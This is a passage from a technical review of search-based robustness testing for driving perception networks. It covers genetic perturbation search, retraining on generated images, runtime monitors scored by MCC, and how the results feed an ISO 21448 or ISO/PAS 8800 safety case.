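| One random variant per image | 65.8% | 43.8% |
| Worst of ten random variants | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| SENSEI, population of ten | 79.9% | 66.0% |

SENSEI beat random augmentation by 14 and 22 percentage points, but about two thirds of that gain came from choosing the worst of ten random variants. The genetic search added the other 5 to 7 points. It helped on every network, and helped more when there were more kinds of change to combine.

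SENSEI also did 10 to 27 points better than finding bad variants after training and then retraining on them. But the retraining made only five extra passes through the data and used the same variants each time, so a longer retraining might have narrowed the gap. With SENSEI, accuracy on unaltered images rose on four of the five datasets but fell from 92.8% to 89.5% on the fifth, a set of clothing images.

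Training time matters in practice. *Towards Building Robust DNN Applications*, an industrial study of user-interface images, also found that genetic augmentation worked better than two random methods for classification, but concluded that augmentation must not slow development. A version of SENSEI that skips images the network already handles well took on average 25% less time than the worst-of-ten method, but its robust accuracy was between half a point and two points lower than the full version's.

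### Retraining on realistic images

*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) presents DESIGNATE, which searches for difficult street scenes instead of image effects. A genetic algorithm chooses the position and direction of a car in a simulator. The simulator produces a map showing which pixels are road, building or vehicle, and a generative network turns this map into a realistic street image. The algorithm searches for images that differ from one another and in which the tested network marks car pixels poorly.

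The generative network sometimes leaves out a car that is on the map, which makes a correct prediction look wrong. Attaoui and colleagues therefore excluded images on which the tested network did much worse than on the plain simulator version of the same scene.

The DESIGNATE study retrained the network on its 2,975 original photographs and up to 900 generated images. It then measured the overlap between predicted and true car pixels on 500 real photographs that the search had not used. The study repeated the retraining ten times.

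| Images added for retraining | Median overlap | Overlap at the 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None, original network | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| None, 100 more passes through the original data | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Random scenes, made realistic | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Search for low overlap only | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Search without the generative network | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.90 | 0.34 |

This is better evidence than SEDE's gains because the test photographs were separate from the search. The improvement at the 5th percentile is particularly relevant to safety, since no other method in the comparison improved the worst results. But the experiment covered only one network and one set of European street scenes.

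The search that targeted only low overlap found harder images than DESIGNATE did (median overlap 0.67 versus 0.77), but those images were less useful for retraining. Variety seems to matter more than difficulty for retraining. *FuzzInsight* (2026) similarly found that retraining worked best when the new images came from varied starting images.

### Checking that the fix goes beyond the search

Retraining can teach a model to cope with a particular smoke filter but leave it just as weak in other conditions. *RobOT*, a 2021 paper on a testing method, warns against assuming that generated tests will improve robustness. Gao and colleagues tested the networks trained with SENSEI on the same kinds of change used in training, and acknowledge that the gains may not carry over to other kinds.

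Very large gains from retraining can be misleading. *FuzzInsight* reports improvements of up to 86.78 percentage points, which is possible only if the original model was right on at most about 13% of the test images. A model would score that low on a set of known failures, but not on a sample of ordinary driving.

The tester should therefore set aside some effects, scenes and recordings before the search begins, and use them only to judge the repaired model.

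| Test of the repaired model | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|
| Clean images | Retraining has damaged ordinary performance |
| The same effects in new scenes | The model has learned particular images |
| Effects left out of the search and retraining | The model has learned particular filters |
| Real recordings in bad weather | The filters differ too much from real conditions |
| A new search on the repaired model | Other dangerous mixtures remain |

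The effects held out for testing have to differ enough from those used in training. Smoke and fog both lower contrast, so a model trained on smoke may do well in fog and still fail on a wet lens. Holding out a whole group of similar effects is a stricter test.

To compare a model before and after a fix, the tester should run the same random configurations on both versions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 configurations cause a crash before the fix and 10 cause one after it. With two separate random samples, a difference this large could easily be due to chance. But suppose both versions ran the same configurations, and the fix removed 12 crashes and introduced 2. If the fix made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The tester should then reduce the two new crashes in the same way as the original failures.

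### Testing runtime monitors

Retraining rarely removes every failure, so some systems also have a runtime safety monitor that can slow the car down. Many monitors are designed to detect out-of-distribution images. But these images often cause no error, so a monitor can detect them very accurately and still prevent few crashes.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 test runs take place in fog. Without a monitor, 20 of the foggy runs and 5 of the clear ones would end in a crash. Monitor A raises an alarm in every foggy run. Monitor B raises an alarm when there are signs that the detector is failing. Assume every alarm comes early enough to prevent a crash.

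| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in fog | 200 | 44 |
| Alarms in clear weather | 0 | 10 |
| Crashes prevented, of 25 | 20 | 24 |
| Unnecessary alarms | 180 | 30 |
| MCC for recognising fog | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| MCC for predicting crashes | 0.24 | 0.64 |

MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is

MCC = (*TP* · *TN* − *FP* · *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

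For predicting crashes, *TP* counts the alarms in runs that would have ended in a crash, *FP* the other alarms, *FN* the crashes without an alarm, and *TN* the safe runs without one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing. Monitor B prevents more crashes than monitor A with far fewer interruptions, although monitor A looks perfect when judged by its ability to recognise unfamiliar images.

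Ferreira and colleagues also scored monitors separately on recognising OOD images and on cancelling wrong answers, using a benchmark of 79 datasets. They tested three monitors: one examined the image, one the network's internal activity and one its output. Overall, the monitors recognised OOD images no better than guessing. On ordinary traffic signs, the classifier alone had an MCC of 0.96. Adding a monitor that could cancel its answers lowered this to between 0.50 and 0.64, because the monitors rejected so many correct answers.

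The results also varied greatly between effects. The monitor that examined the image scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow but −0.28 on the same signs in heavy fog. On everyday objects, it scored −0.01 in snow and 0.47 in fog. Testers therefore can't assume a monitor that works for one effect or dataset will work for another.

The classifier was a small, old design, and Ferreira and colleagues set the alarm thresholds without OOD images, which they say greatly lowered the scores. Newer monitors may do better, but in their survey *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) conclude that no single monitor covers all the risks. Monitors that examine the image recognise obvious anomalies but have difficulty with rare environmental conditions. Those that examine internal activity often need a lot of computing power, and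 those that examine the output can fail when the network is confident and wrong. Of the 16 methods in the survey's overview, ten are designed at least partly to detect unfamiliar inputs. Only one is designed to detect missed objects, and it uses lidar (laser distance measurements) instead of camera images.

A genetic algorithm can test the detector and monitor together. If an alarm triggers full braking, the stopping margin becomes

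*m* = max(*d*<sub>det</sub>, *d*<sub>mon</sub>) − *d*<sub>stop</sub>,

where *d*<sub>det</sub> is the distance to the pedestrian at the first detection and *d*<sub>mon</sub> the distance at the first alarm. With smoke at 2 and lens water at 4, the detector reports the pedestrian at 10 m, which is too late. An alarm at 14 m would give a margin of 3.67 m and prevent the crash, but an alarm at 9 m would not, even though many benchmarks would count it as correct. By minimising *m*, the search looks for mixtures that defeat both components. A second search can look for harmless mixtures that trigger the monitor, since a car that keeps braking without reason is also dangerous.

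### What the results add to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Two documents from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, are especially relevant to perception models in cars.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise even when no part is broken, for example when a camera system works as designed but cannot see through smoke. The standard defines a functional insufficiency as "an insufficiency inherent in the system that may lead to hazards" (quoted by Schotschneider and colleagues). A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns such a weakness into dangerous behaviour. Fahmy and colleagues note that identifying these conditions is part of the standard, and that engineers need them to estimate how often the car will be exposed to a hazard.

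ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), deals specifically with AI in mass-produced road vehicles. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. ISO's summary of the draft also mentions testing techniques and the evidence such an argument needs. The document does not cover particular AI methods in detail, so developers have to justify for themselves why a perturbation search suits their model. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, so some requirements may change.

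The most useful contribution of a perturbation search is a list of new triggering conditions. The entry for the example failure would record that smoke at 2 with lens water at 4 delays detection to 10 m and leads to an impact at 2 m/s. It should include the software version, scene, random seeds and number of repeated runs so others can reproduce the crash. It should also describe what the developers changed and how the repaired system performed on the held-out tests.

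The search doesn't show how often the condition occurs on real roads. Estimating that requires weather records or data from cars in use. Multiplying separate probabilities can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose a car meets smoke in one of 2,000 approaches to a pedestrian and has a wet lens in one of 50. If the two were independent, they would occur together once in 100,000 approaches. But fire crews spray water where there is smoke. If half of the smoky approaches also involve a wet lens, the combination occurs once in 4,000 approaches, or 25 times as often.

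If a safety case needs a failure rate, it should be estimated from a separate random sample, because the share of candidates that fail in a guided search does not measure that rate.

A dangerous mixture may exist even if the search finds none. The safety case should state the effects, levels, scenes and budget, so that a reader can see what the search could have found. The tester can also check the search by planting a known failure, for example by altering a copy of the detector so that it ignores pedestrians under one mixture. If ten searches with different random seeds all find the planted failure, the tester can be 95% confident that a single search has at least a 74% chance of finding it. This applies only to failures about as easy to find as the planted one, so it is best to plant several, including some that need three effects at once.
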